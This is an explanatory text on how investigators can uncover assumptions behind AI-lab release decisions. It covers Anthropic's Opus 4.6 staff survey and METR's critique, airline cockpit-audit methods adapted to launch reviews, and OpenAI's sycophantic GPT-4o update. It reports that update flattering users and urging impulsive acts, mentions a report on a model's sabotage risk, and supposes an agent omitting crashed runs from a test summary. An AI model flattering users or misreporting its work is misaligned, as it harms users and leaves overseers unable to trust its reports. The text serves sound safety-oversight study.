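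In Militello's study, two readers separately coded 24 of the 117 points at which a nurse's view changed, and one reader then coded the rest. The two readers' agreement (kappa) was about 0.81 for the signs the nurse noticed and 0.82 for how worried she was, but only 0.50 for what she did. A lab investigator who got a kappa as low as 0.50 should look at the disagreements and probably rewrite the definition. Even a high kappa shows only that the readers interpreted the words the same way, and they may both be wrong about the manager.

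Counts across several interviews need similar care. McLean warns that respondents who didn't express a view didn't necessarily disagree with it, because not every subject came up in every interview. If four out of ten managers mention a competitor, the investigator can't conclude that competitors made no difference to the other six.

The investigator should then take the draft assumption back to the person it describes. Many of McLean's participants commented on early drafts. For the Thursday manager, the draft might read, "You treat a concern without a figure as too weak to delay a release, even when nobody has had time to get the figure." The investigator should ask where the draft is wrong rather than whether the manager agrees. The draft should be specific enough that it could be wrong, because people often accept a vague description of themselves out of politeness.

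The manager's reply is more evidence, but it doesn't settle the question, because they may accept the draft for sounding perceptive or reject it for being unflattering. The investigator should keep the original wording alongside any correction, since the manager may soften it after having time to reflect. The most useful reply is a counterexample. If the manager says "that's not right, I held an update in March because one tester had a bad feeling about it", the investigator can find out what happened in March and what was different about that tester.

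## What happened when Anthropic surveyed its own staff?

An interviewer can follow up on an odd answer, but a survey's questions are fixed in advance, so an assumption in their wording affects everyone who responds. Anthropic provided an unusually well-documented example in February 2026, when it surveyed 16 employees to help decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a safety threshold.

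A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company regarded this as an early warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. If a model crossed the threshold, the scaling policy required Anthropic to protect it strongly against theft and to explain in writing how the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), one team reported on the model's abilities and another criticised the report, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement.

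### Why a survey became the main evidence

Anthropic had built automated tests for this purpose. A low score would rule out that the model had reached the threshold, because a model that failed simple research tasks could hardly do a researcher's whole job. A high score would leave open whether the model could do the job.

Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of these tests for them to rule anything out. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.612, just above the limit of 0.6. Another test was to make code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) and 427-fold with an experimental one. It still failed some tests, including the harder part of a task to build a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

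The automated tests covered work that takes a person hours or days, but researchers have to manage unclear projects for weeks. Surveying people who used the model in their own research was a sensible way to fill that gap. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less may also know less about what it can do.

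Anthropic asked the 16 staff members whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. It did not decide beforehand how many would have to say yes, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers across most kinds of work.

### How five dissenters became none

Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

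Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had been judging an easier or different threshold, or rated the model's abilities lower on reflection. It reported the result as 0 out of 16.

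Anthropic disclosed the original split in the system card but left it out of the card's opening summary. The summary says that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolding, and that some of them thought powerful enough scaffolding and tools would already bring it close to the threshold. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", without mentioning the five.

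In May, METR (2026) published two versions of an external review of that report. The first assessed the report as it stood, and the second allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix to the second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but a missing answer shouldn't be counted as a no. METR suggested reporting that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not directly answer.

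### The faults in the survey

METR considered the answer scale one of the more serious problems. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought a replacement almost impossible had to choose the same answer as someone who put the chance just under 50%.

Some arithmetic shows how much this hides. Here are three imaginary groups of 16 people:

| What they privately believe | Answers of "<50% chance" | Average estimate |
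|---|---|---|
| All 16 think the chance is 1% | 16 | 1% |
| Eight think it is 1% and eight think it is 49% | 16 | 25% |
| All 16 think it is 49% | 16 | 49% |

All three groups would have given Anthropic identical results. Surveying 1,600 people would not have helped, because they would have had the same answer options.

If "unlikely" means 0% to 50%, "likely" means 50% to 100%, and "already possible" means 100%, the lowest possible average of the original answers is (11 × 0 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 16, or about 22%. The highest is (11 × 50 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 100) / 16, or about 66%. An average near zero became possible only after Anthropic had contacted the five dissenters. These figures are only illustrative, because staff were answering about their own areas of work. Two people could be right that the model could replace a junior colleague in their area, even if it did not meet a threshold that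 covers the whole company.

The wording may also have led people to give lower estimates. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is the next of Anthropic's AI safety levels), and its opening described it as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could tell from this what the company expected and that a yes might have serious consequences. METR called these minor issues and said it was not inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose.

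METR also thought the follow-up might bias the results, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also contacted only the five dissenters, so the follow-up could lower the number of dissenters but not raise it.

Finally, the sample was small. If 17% of technical staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). Even a large sample might give the wrong answer. METR's experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge such effects on their own work. It especially doubted estimates of a model's best performance from people who had spent little time using it.

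### The assumptions behind the result

Anthropic asked staff about the model's capability. It did not ask how likely a replacement would have to be before they wanted more safeguards, or how long a delay they would accept. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how those 16 people would make a safety trade-off, and better evidence of the assumptions made by whoever wrote the questions and relied on the results.

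One apparent assumption is that a risk can be ruled out if it is less likely than not. METR said the scale could not provide a high level of assurance, but it did not say that anyone at Anthropic considered a 49% chance acceptable. That assumption is inferred from the survey's design, which has other possible explanations. Whoever wrote the survey may have copied the scale from an earlier one, or may have expected the written comments to provide the missing detail.

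A cut-off of 50% also implies a value judgement. Suppose a precaution costs C and would completely prevent a harm of size H that would otherwise occur with probability p. The precaution is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C / H. A cut-off of 50% makes sense if the harm is only twice as bad as the cost of the precaution. If the harm is a hundred times as bad, the cut-off should be 1%. Staff could agree about the model's abilities and still disagree about the cut-off.

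Anthropic also seems to have assumed that the dissenters had misunderstood the question and the other eleven had not. METR pointed out that Anthropic followed up selectively, but it is again an inference that Anthropic made this assumption about the eleven. If all five dissenters were answering a different question or changed their minds after a short conversation, the question was probably hard to answer. Some of the eleven may have pictured a harder threshold, such as replacing an experienced researcher. Anthropic did not report checking for this.

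Anthropic had put two other assumptions at least partly in writing. In the Risk Report, it called AI research the field it understood best and its "early proxy" for automated research in other fields, but gave no reasons for this belief. METR thought the belief was probably correct but asked Anthropic to argue for it explicitly, for example by comparing AI with human experts in several fields. Without that argument, readers can't tell why they should expect a model that falls short as an AI researcher not to be dangerous already in, say, cyberwarfare.

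The Risk Report also treated the lack of *full* automation as enough reason to consider the risk low for now. METR disputed this, arguing that progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction. Anthropic recognised this possibility in the report's recommendations for the industry, which cover AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It had also looked for acceleration in its models' performance over time. Its best estimate was that progress had been fairly steady, but it had low confidence in this.

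### The conclusion may still have been right

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it objected to the evidence. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original Risk Report. METR also had its own tests of the model, and after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any field that mattered for the risk. Anthropic had also shared further details, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR considered them meaningful evidence that the risk was lower.

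The months of public use can't justify the February decision, because nobody had that evidence yet. But besides the survey, Anthropic had by then examined how its staff used the model and found that it had failed at many real research tasks that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher.

METR also had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had seen only summaries of them. The dissenters may have misread the question.

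Anthropic did not treat the survey as conclusive. It described the model as in a "gray zone" and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such reports after its previous model so that its safeguards would not depend on difficult, subjective judgements about capability. The required security was already in place, so Anthropic had taken the main precautions that the threshold called for even if the survey was wrong. This is evidence against the idea that its leaders followed a simple "under 50% is safe" rule. They may have relied on the survey to describe the risk as very low, but not to decide which safeguards to use.

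### What later system cards relied on

Anthropic surveyed staff again for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it announced in April 2026. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

A reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos the system card* raises the question of who has the burden of proof. The reader corrected a slip in Mowshowitz's wording so that he was asking whether the results were inconsistent with the model *being* a drop-in replacement, and he answered that they did not seem to be. Someone who assumes the model is below the threshold will look for many "yes" answers, while someone who wants the threshold ruled out will ask whether the "no" answers are strong enough. The two worried testers on Thursday faced the same disagreement.

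The Mythos card also mentioned a fourfold increase in productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what that figure meant and how far it reflected the company's own view. The Opus 4.6 survey had a similar problem. Staff estimates of how much the model had increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and the spread could reflect different jobs or different ideas of productivity.

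Later cards gave less visible weight to staff surveys. In May, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. This comparison avoids repeating the whole assessment, but it carries over any mistake about the earlier model. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic AI-caused acceleration. The acceleration test addresses METR's objection about full automation, although Anthropic had introduced the test in version 3.0 of its scaling policy, before METR's review.

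### Writing a better staff survey

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting staff write in any percentage. METR also wanted Anthropic to report what access participants had to the model and for how long.

A better version of the main question might be: "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that within three months this model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher on your team?" The survey should explain what "all the work" includes and how much human help is allowed. It should then ask which tasks each person had in mind, so that an analyst can spot those who answered a different question without contacting them. Someone could also check a few of those tasks against records of what the model has done.

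The answer scale matters just as much in smaller decisions. If a manager asked six testers whether an update was "more likely than not" to damage a customer's files, all six might say no, even if two of them were worried because they thought the chance was 30%. The manager would then record unanimous support for the release.

If some answers need clarification, the investigator should contact everyone, or a random selection that includes people who gave the expected answer. Everyone should get the same questions, preferably from someone with no stake in the result. The published results should show both the first and the revised answers, and count anyone who didn't answer as missing.

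To learn about safety trade-offs, the survey also needs a question about values, such as "How high would that probability have to be before you would delay the release by a month?" Two employees might both put the chance of replacement at 10%, but one would delay at 5% and the other only at 40%.

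## What does watching the work add?

Surveys and interviews collect what people say about their work, and an observer can compare that with what they do. Work as described is the job as it appears in procedures, training and policy, while work as done is how people carry it out on an ordinary day, with a deadline, missing information and colleagues they don't want to annoy.

Airlines began to examine this difference in the 1990s. Managers at Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used the airline's new course on cockpit teamwork on ordinary flights, so observers from the airline and the University of Texas sat in on more than 450 scheduled flights (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, 2003). More than ten airlines held such audits in the early 1990s. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports in its manual *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002)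 that what crews did was "quite different" from what training departments described.

ICAO's explanation for the difference is that crews in a simulator follow procedures because they have no schedule to keep. On a real flight they have to balance safety against the schedule, and over time they find shortcuts around clumsy procedures. The shortcuts come to seem normal, so nobody reports them. ICAO calls this normalisation of deviance, a term best known from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster.

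Something similar could happen at the invented lab. Its procedure might require the team to review testers' concerns before every release, but the review might take place in the last five minutes of a meeting held three hours before the release. The manager could still truthfully tell an interviewer that the team had reviewed every concern.

### What an observer would notice on Thursday

An observer at the nine o'clock meeting would have seen the manager ask the two testers how often the update changes the wrong files, while nobody asked the product team to show that such errors are rare. The observer could have learned who had to prove their case just by writing down whom the manager asked, whereas the interviewer needed two well-chosen questions to find out.

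The observer can also hear whether anyone replies to an objection. The manager may later remember discussing the testers' concern, when somebody only nodded and moved on to the next item.

The release date may be the clearest example. People in the meeting might propose more monitoring, a smaller release or a different announcement, but never a different date. If an interviewer asked, the manager would probably say the date could have moved, even though nobody in the meeting acted as if it could.

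Omissions are harder to observe, because every meeting leaves out countless subjects. The observer needs a list of subjects beforehand, drawn from the testers' notes and from problems with earlier releases. If the list includes customers who have no backups and nobody mentions them, the observer can record a specific omission. The manager couldn't have reported it in an interview if the question had never occurred to them.

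But the observer can't see why anyone stayed silent, and has to ask them afterwards. It helps to have a particular moment to ask about.

### Months inside a technical team

In ethnography, a researcher spends months or years with a group, takes notes on ordinary events, and gradually learns what its members take for granted. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did this among AI researchers who built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. The builders collected the specialist's knowledge and turned it into a form a computer could use.

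Forsythe argued in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that these researchers used the word "work" very selectively. When they described their own work, they left out a good deal, including their part in choosing and interpreting what the specialists told them. They studied the specialists' work just as selectively, so their programs contained only part of the specialists' expertise and failed in real situations. The researchers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought the researchers' tacit assumptions were partly to blame.

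Anyone who interviews engineers could make the same mistake. An engineer describing the day before the Thursday release may mention running the tests but leave out the half hour they spent persuading a colleague that one odd result was a glitch. An interviewer who also thinks of work as running tests won't ask about that conversation, although it may have determined what counted as a failure. A researcher at the next desk would have heard it.

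It is easier to show that the builders left things out than to show that the omissions made their programs fail. Expert systems might have struggled in real situations even with a fuller account of the experts' work.

*Making data science systems work* (Passi and Sengers, 2020) draws on six months of fieldwork with a company's data-science team. It describes how people on one project negotiated what their system should do, how it should do it, and how to judge whether it worked. Two related papers, apparently about the same fieldwork, show how much effort the fieldwork took. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) reports more than 50 interviews and over 400 pages of notes. *Trust in Data Science* (2020) describes the researcher as a working member of the team of eight to eleven people and the lead data scientist on two of its projects.

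Negotiations like these could matter a great deal to a launch review. Everyone at the Thursday meeting knows that the update passed its formal tests. But months earlier, the team may have argued about whether changing an extra file should count as a failure, and left it out of the tests because they couldn't agree on a definition. The word "passed" doesn't reveal that disagreement, so an investigator who asks only about the week of the release will miss it.

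The company in these papers applied data science in businesses such as health and cars. More recently, Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights* studied how scientists in several computer-vision research labs develop models and build the datasets used to compare them. None of these studies covers launch reviews at companies like OpenAI or Anthropic. They give an investigator good reasons to watch for negotiations over what counts as working, but no evidence of how those companies settle them.

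### Coding ordinary flights

Few labs would let a researcher stay for months, and one person's field notes are hard for others to check. The audits that began at Delta became a more structured method, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on a routine flight and records what happens using fixed categories.

The observer notes threats, which are difficulties from outside the crew, such as a storm or a mistaken instruction from air traffic control, and sorts the crew's own errors into five types. The launch-review examples here are invented.

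| Type of error | In a cockpit | In a launch review |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional non-compliance | Doing a checklist from memory to save time | Skipping a required test to keep the date |
| Procedural | Setting the wrong altitude by mistake | Running a required test on last week's version |
| Communication | Misunderstanding air traffic control | Passing on a tester's warning as "a minor issue" |
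| Proficiency | Lacking the knowledge or skill to fly a manoeuvre | Being unable to interpret a test result |
| Operational decision | Flying through known wind shear instead of going around | Releasing an update without measuring a reported fault |

For each error, the observer records whether the crew caught it, made it worse, or failed to respond. The observer then records whether the error had no consequences, led to another error, or put the aircraft in an unnecessarily risky state, such as the wrong altitude. Harmless errors are recorded too, so an airline can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

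The operational decision is closest to a safety trade-off because no procedure settles it. ICAO counts such a decision as an error if it needlessly compromises safety and at least one of three conditions holds: the crew rejected a more cautious option "within operational reason", nobody said the decision aloud, or the crew had time to evaluate it and didn't use that time well.

The Thursday release might meet the first condition, since the manager could have waited a week. But the manager thought a week's delay was unreasonable, and the testers may have disagreed. An observer who codes the release as an error sides with the testers. At a launch review, the observer would do better to record what people said and did, and judge it later.

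Managers and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations for discipline. Observers don't write down names, dates or flight numbers, and any crew can refuse to take part without giving a reason. The forms often go straight to an outside organisation. ICAO reported in 2002 that nobody had used any of more than 6,000 observations to discipline a pilot. Klinect and colleagues made the same claim a year later about 2,200 flights. The totals differ, perhaps because ICAO included earlier audits. Both claims come from people who promoted the method.

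*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from more than 20,000 audit observations at over 70 airlines, provided by James Klinect, who runs the company that collects them. Observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Flights with no intentional departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, those with one averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. The number of threats was about the same in all three groups, so difficult conditions don't obviously explain the difference.

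The way observers code errors may explain some of this. Klinect acknowledged that observers have to infer a pilot's intent from behaviour. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times, observers record a single intentional error. Careless crews are therefore more likely to be put in the intentional group, and they would make more mistakes of other kinds anyway.

A smaller result better shows how assumptions survive. On 4% of flights, the aircraft came in to land too fast, too steeply or out of line. Only 3% of those crews broke off the landing, while 87% continued and landed uneventfully, and 10% landed long, short or well off the centre line. A pilot who has continued from several poor approaches and landed safely each time seems to have good evidence that continuing is fine. A manager who has released five updates with extra monitoring and had no trouble is in much the same position.

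Practice can vary widely even within one company. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) compared four fleets at a single airline and found that intentional non-compliance made up between 17% and 53% of errors. An average for the whole airline would have hidden this range, and an average for a whole lab could hide similar differences between teams. The paper also warns that frequent violations may mean that crews disregard the rules or that the rules are badly designed. An observer who sees a team skip a step should therefore find out whether the step was useful.

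### An observation sheet for a launch review

The sheet below adapts this approach to a meeting. Two observers who fill it in separately should get nearly the same result. The last column shows how they might code the invented Thursday meeting.

| | What to record | Codes | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply to each safety objection | Evidence / a date or competitor / another reason / no reply | Another reason: "we'll add monitoring" |
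| 2 | Whom anyone asked for more evidence about it | The objectors / those proposing release / both / nobody | The objectors |
| 3 | What changed after it | The date / the size of the release / safeguards / nothing | Safeguards |
| 4 | Whether anyone proposed a later date | Yes, and others discussed it / yes, without discussion / no | No |
| 5 | Whether anyone named a finding that would stop the release | Yes, with a figure / yes, without one / no | No |
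| 6 | What people said about undoing the release | Gave evidence / asserted it was possible / nothing | Asserted it |
| 7 | Which details of monitoring people named | One point each for the warning sign, the person watching and the time limit | 1: three days |
| 8 | Each concern on the list made beforehand | Raised by its author / raised by someone else / not raised | File changes: raised by a tester. Missing backups: not raised |

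Observers fill in the first three rows for every objection. They need a shared definition of an objection, such as any statement that the release might cause harm or that nobody knows enough to tell whether it will. A repeated objection counts once. If a reply fits two codes, both observers use the one listed first. They should practise on recordings of old meetings and rewrite any item on which their kappa, the measure of agreement already used for interviews, stays low. LOSA observers train for five days, including two days of trial flights and a final session to compare their coding.

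Row 5 is useful alongside the interview two weeks later, when the manager said that a fault in one task out of fifty would have stopped the release. If nobody mentioned such a figure on Thursday, the testers had no way to know what they needed to show.

A set of meetings can reveal a pattern that no single meeting would. Suppose observers attend ten reviews and record 20 safety objections, eight with a figure attached and 12 without:

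| | Answered with evidence | Answered with a date | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with a figure (8) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Objection without a figure (12) | 2 | 5 | 5 |

People answered 75% of the measured objections with evidence but only about 17% of the unmeasured ones. That fits the assumption that unmeasured unease is weak evidence, but measured concerns may also be easier to answer with another measurement. To distinguish the two explanations, observers could look for unmeasured concerns that the team had the data to answer and see whether anyone used it.

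Ten meetings are also a small sample. ICAO recommends observing about 50 randomly chosen crews in a large fleet and treats results from fewer than 25 as case studies. It counts crews rather than flights, because an observer who watches one crew twice learns mostly about that crew. Similarly, an observer who watches ten reviews led by the same manager may learn little about how other managers at the lab decide.

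If executives respond to bad results by setting a target, such as answering 90% of objections with evidence, a team could meet it by attaching an irrelevant chart to every reply or by discouraging objections that are hard to answer. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of fix. They draw on studies of disasters to argue that a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power, and that engineers are wrong to treat it as a component to install.

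Kroll and colleagues also argue that permission to raise a concern does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand when a concern will be decisive. They note that in experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effects when their dissent wasn't authentic. A lab could therefore hear plenty of objections in its meetings and still release everything on schedule, which is why the question in row 3 is what changed. Kroll and colleagues' argument rests on past accidents and other research and doesn't measure how AI labs behave, but it is a good reason to keep using the sheet for investigation and not as a scorecard.

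### Do people act normally in front of an observer?

LOSA's designers worried that pilots would behave better than usual when observed. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, holds that people "work to the rules" for an auditor but soon relax when a colleague is watching, though it offers no data for this. Klinect's account is more persuasive. He said some crews talk openly in front of observers about breaking procedures, so being watched doesn't stop all rule-breaking.

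Being watched may change behaviour more in a launch review than in a cockpit. Pilots may think a checklist done from memory is harmless, whereas a manager knows that "we can't give our rival another week" would look bad in a newspaper. To check for this effect, observers can attend for several months and compare early meetings with later ones. If the share of objections answered with evidence falls from 60% in the first month to 30% in the third, the observers' presence probably raised the first figure. The drop would also show which behaviour people thought they ought to display.

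People can't easily hide a habit they haven't noticed, so a manager who always asks objectors for proof will probably keep doing it until someone points it out. Observers should therefore explain the purpose and safeguards at the start but, if everyone agrees, wait until the end to show participants the codes. Waiting won't help if the manager settles the matter privately before the meeting.

Observers can change as well. A researcher who spends six months helping to build a team's products will probably come to like the team and may stop noticing what once seemed odd. Writing down first impressions in the first week helps. LOSA's observers are mostly the airline's own pilots, so that crews are less suspicious and behave more normally. Two or three retired pilots from outside typically join them. A lab could likewise pair one of its engineers with an outsider, who should write up the meeting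 before hearing the engineer's explanation.

Airlines also hold a meeting where staff correct coding mistakes, such as a missed callout recorded as a procedural error when no written procedure requires the callout. The people checking a launch-review sheet should likewise correct misheard remarks and wrong codes, but they should keep entries that describe conduct within policy. At a lab whose policy requires only "acceptable risk", deleting those entries would remove nearly everything of interest.

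Much of the work at a lab may happen outside meetings. For example, a tester raises a concern in a chat thread on Wednesday, three people react with a thumbs-up, and by Thursday's meeting everyone considers it dealt with. Observers can apply the same sheet to the thread if they have permission to read it, and the time stamps show how long each objection waited for a reply. They will still miss private messages and phone calls, and a thumbs-up could mean that someone agrees, has seen the message, or wants the discussion to end.

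An observer can also miss what is left out by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose an agent runs the tests overnight and writes a summary that omits three runs that crashed. No person decided to omit them, so there was no conversation to overhear. The observer can record what the engineer asked the agent to do, whether the engineer opened the full results, and whether anyone at the meeting asked how the agent had produced the summary. If nobody asked, the release depended on the assumption that the summary was complete. Someone has to check the agent's logs to find out whether it was.

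## What can decision records show?

An analyst can read decision records years later, whereas an observer has to be present when people decide. Decision records are documents produced during or after a decision that show options, evidence or reasons, such as minutes, emails, test results, system cards and incident reports. They rarely list assumptions, so the analyst has to infer them by comparing the evidence in the record with the choice people made.

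### Reading a record in five steps

1. List the options that were open, including any that the record leaves out.
2. List the evidence that the record cites.
3. Ask what must be true for that evidence to justify the choice over the other options.
4. Mark which of these premises somebody wrote down.
5. Note what the record omits, such as who objected, who decided, and what a delay would have cost.

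For step 3, it helps to imagine a colleague who accepts all the evidence but would have chosen differently, and to ask what that colleague doubts. The answers are only candidate assumptions, like the five listed for the Thursday release.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes the evidence for and against the launch, which the company had come to regret.

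OpenAI trains such updates by rating the model's answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This time, it had added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main rating that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it. It could also have taken a few days to find out what was bothering its testers, removed some of the changes, or offered the update to volunteers first. It later promised to try a volunteer phase for some launches, so that option was probably practical.

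**Evidence.** The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's written guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

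The table covers steps 3 and 4.

| What must be true for the launch to make sense | Does OpenAI state it? |
|---|---|
| The automated tests would reveal a serious fault in behaviour | Yes, as a mistake: they "weren't broad or deep enough" |
| The A/B tests measured the behaviour that mattered | Yes, as a mistake: they lacked the right signals |
| Experts' unease counts for less than good figures | Yes, as a mistake: it should have paid closer attention |
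| A fault in personality is no reason to block a launch | Nearly: it promises to treat such faults as a reason in future |
| What users approve of is good for them | Partly: it notes that their feedback can favour agreeable answers |
| People who like the model in a short trial will be well served by it for months | No |
| Withdrawing the update would undo most of any harm | No |

The "yes" answers need some caution, because OpenAI named these beliefs after the launch had failed. Somebody may have argued in April that the tests were broad enough, or the question may never have come up.

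The premise about users' approval is an inference, and another premise would also explain the launch. Managers may have valued approval because satisfied users come back, whether or not the product is good for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) provides some evidence about this. It is a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B tests preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

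OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. She came close to stating the missing premise. The two explanations are hard to separate because someone who believes that returning proves usefulness will see no conflict between helping users and increasing use.

OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision, how many experts objected, what they had noticed, or how strongly the trial users preferred the update. It says A/B tests generally measure "usage patterns", among other things, but doesn't report them for this update.

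The two accounts also differ about what the experts knew. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team that ran these checks had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem there but never entered it in the test results. Managers made a stronger assumption if they dismissed a specific problem because nobody had a score for it than if they dismissed a vague feeling. Dated messages from the channel would help show which they dismissed.

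Readers drew different lessons from the account. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* focused on the missing test for sycophancy. If OpenAI only adds that test, it will be better at catching sycophancy, but managers may still discount experts who notice a problem that nobody has learned to measure.

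### Did OpenAI change how it decides?

OpenAI promised six changes. It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, sometimes add a volunteer phase, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated and A/B tests, check more carefully whether models follow its guidelines, and tell users more about updates. The promise about approval was the most demanding because it committed OpenAI to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

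There is some evidence of better testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, that the company created for an October 2025 update. OpenAI also reports that, by its own measurement, work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found improvement, with GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

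None of this shows that hands-on testers now have more influence over launches. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could pursue that goal and still listen to its testers, but the pressure that may have favoured the April launch remained. The clearest evidence that testers had gained influence would be a launch that OpenAI stopped because they were uneasy, even though the A/B results looked good. Its decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence because it followed a series of security incidents.

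OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update was also a trade-off. The company told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced responses". But Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. An analyst who reads the May account only as an explanation of the launch could miss this second decision.

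### What an incident report reveals about earlier beliefs

The most useful sentences in an incident report connect a belief people held at the time with something they did because of it. For example, OpenAI wrote that it hadn't announced the April update because it had expected the changes to be "fairly subtle". A statement like this is better evidence of an earlier belief than a list of lessons, which mostly covers what the company learned afterwards.

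A company's promised changes can also give clues to its earlier assumptions. If it says it will now require formal approval of a model's behaviour, it probably did not require it before. The promise alone doesn't show whether managers had thought the approval unnecessary or had never considered it.

An incident report may also present one belief as the whole company's when its staff disagreed. OpenAI wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen less of this even a year earlier. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe employees debating emotional dependence in 2020, when an app for creating chatbot companions used OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's account may accurately describe what its product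 managers were thinking about without covering what everyone at the company knew.

Companies also write these reports for particular readers. OpenAI was addressing users and critics a week after an embarrassing failure, and a gap in testing is easier to admit than a preference for higher usage. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's explanation is false. By November, the company was facing five wrongful death lawsuits, so lawyers would have read anything it wrote about the update by then.

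### How NASA's records overturned the obvious explanation

An analyst with far more documents can still start with the wrong explanation, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan did when she studied the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at a contractor had warned that cold weather might affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster suggested that NASA's managers, under pressure to stay on schedule, had knowingly taken a risk and broken the agency's rules.

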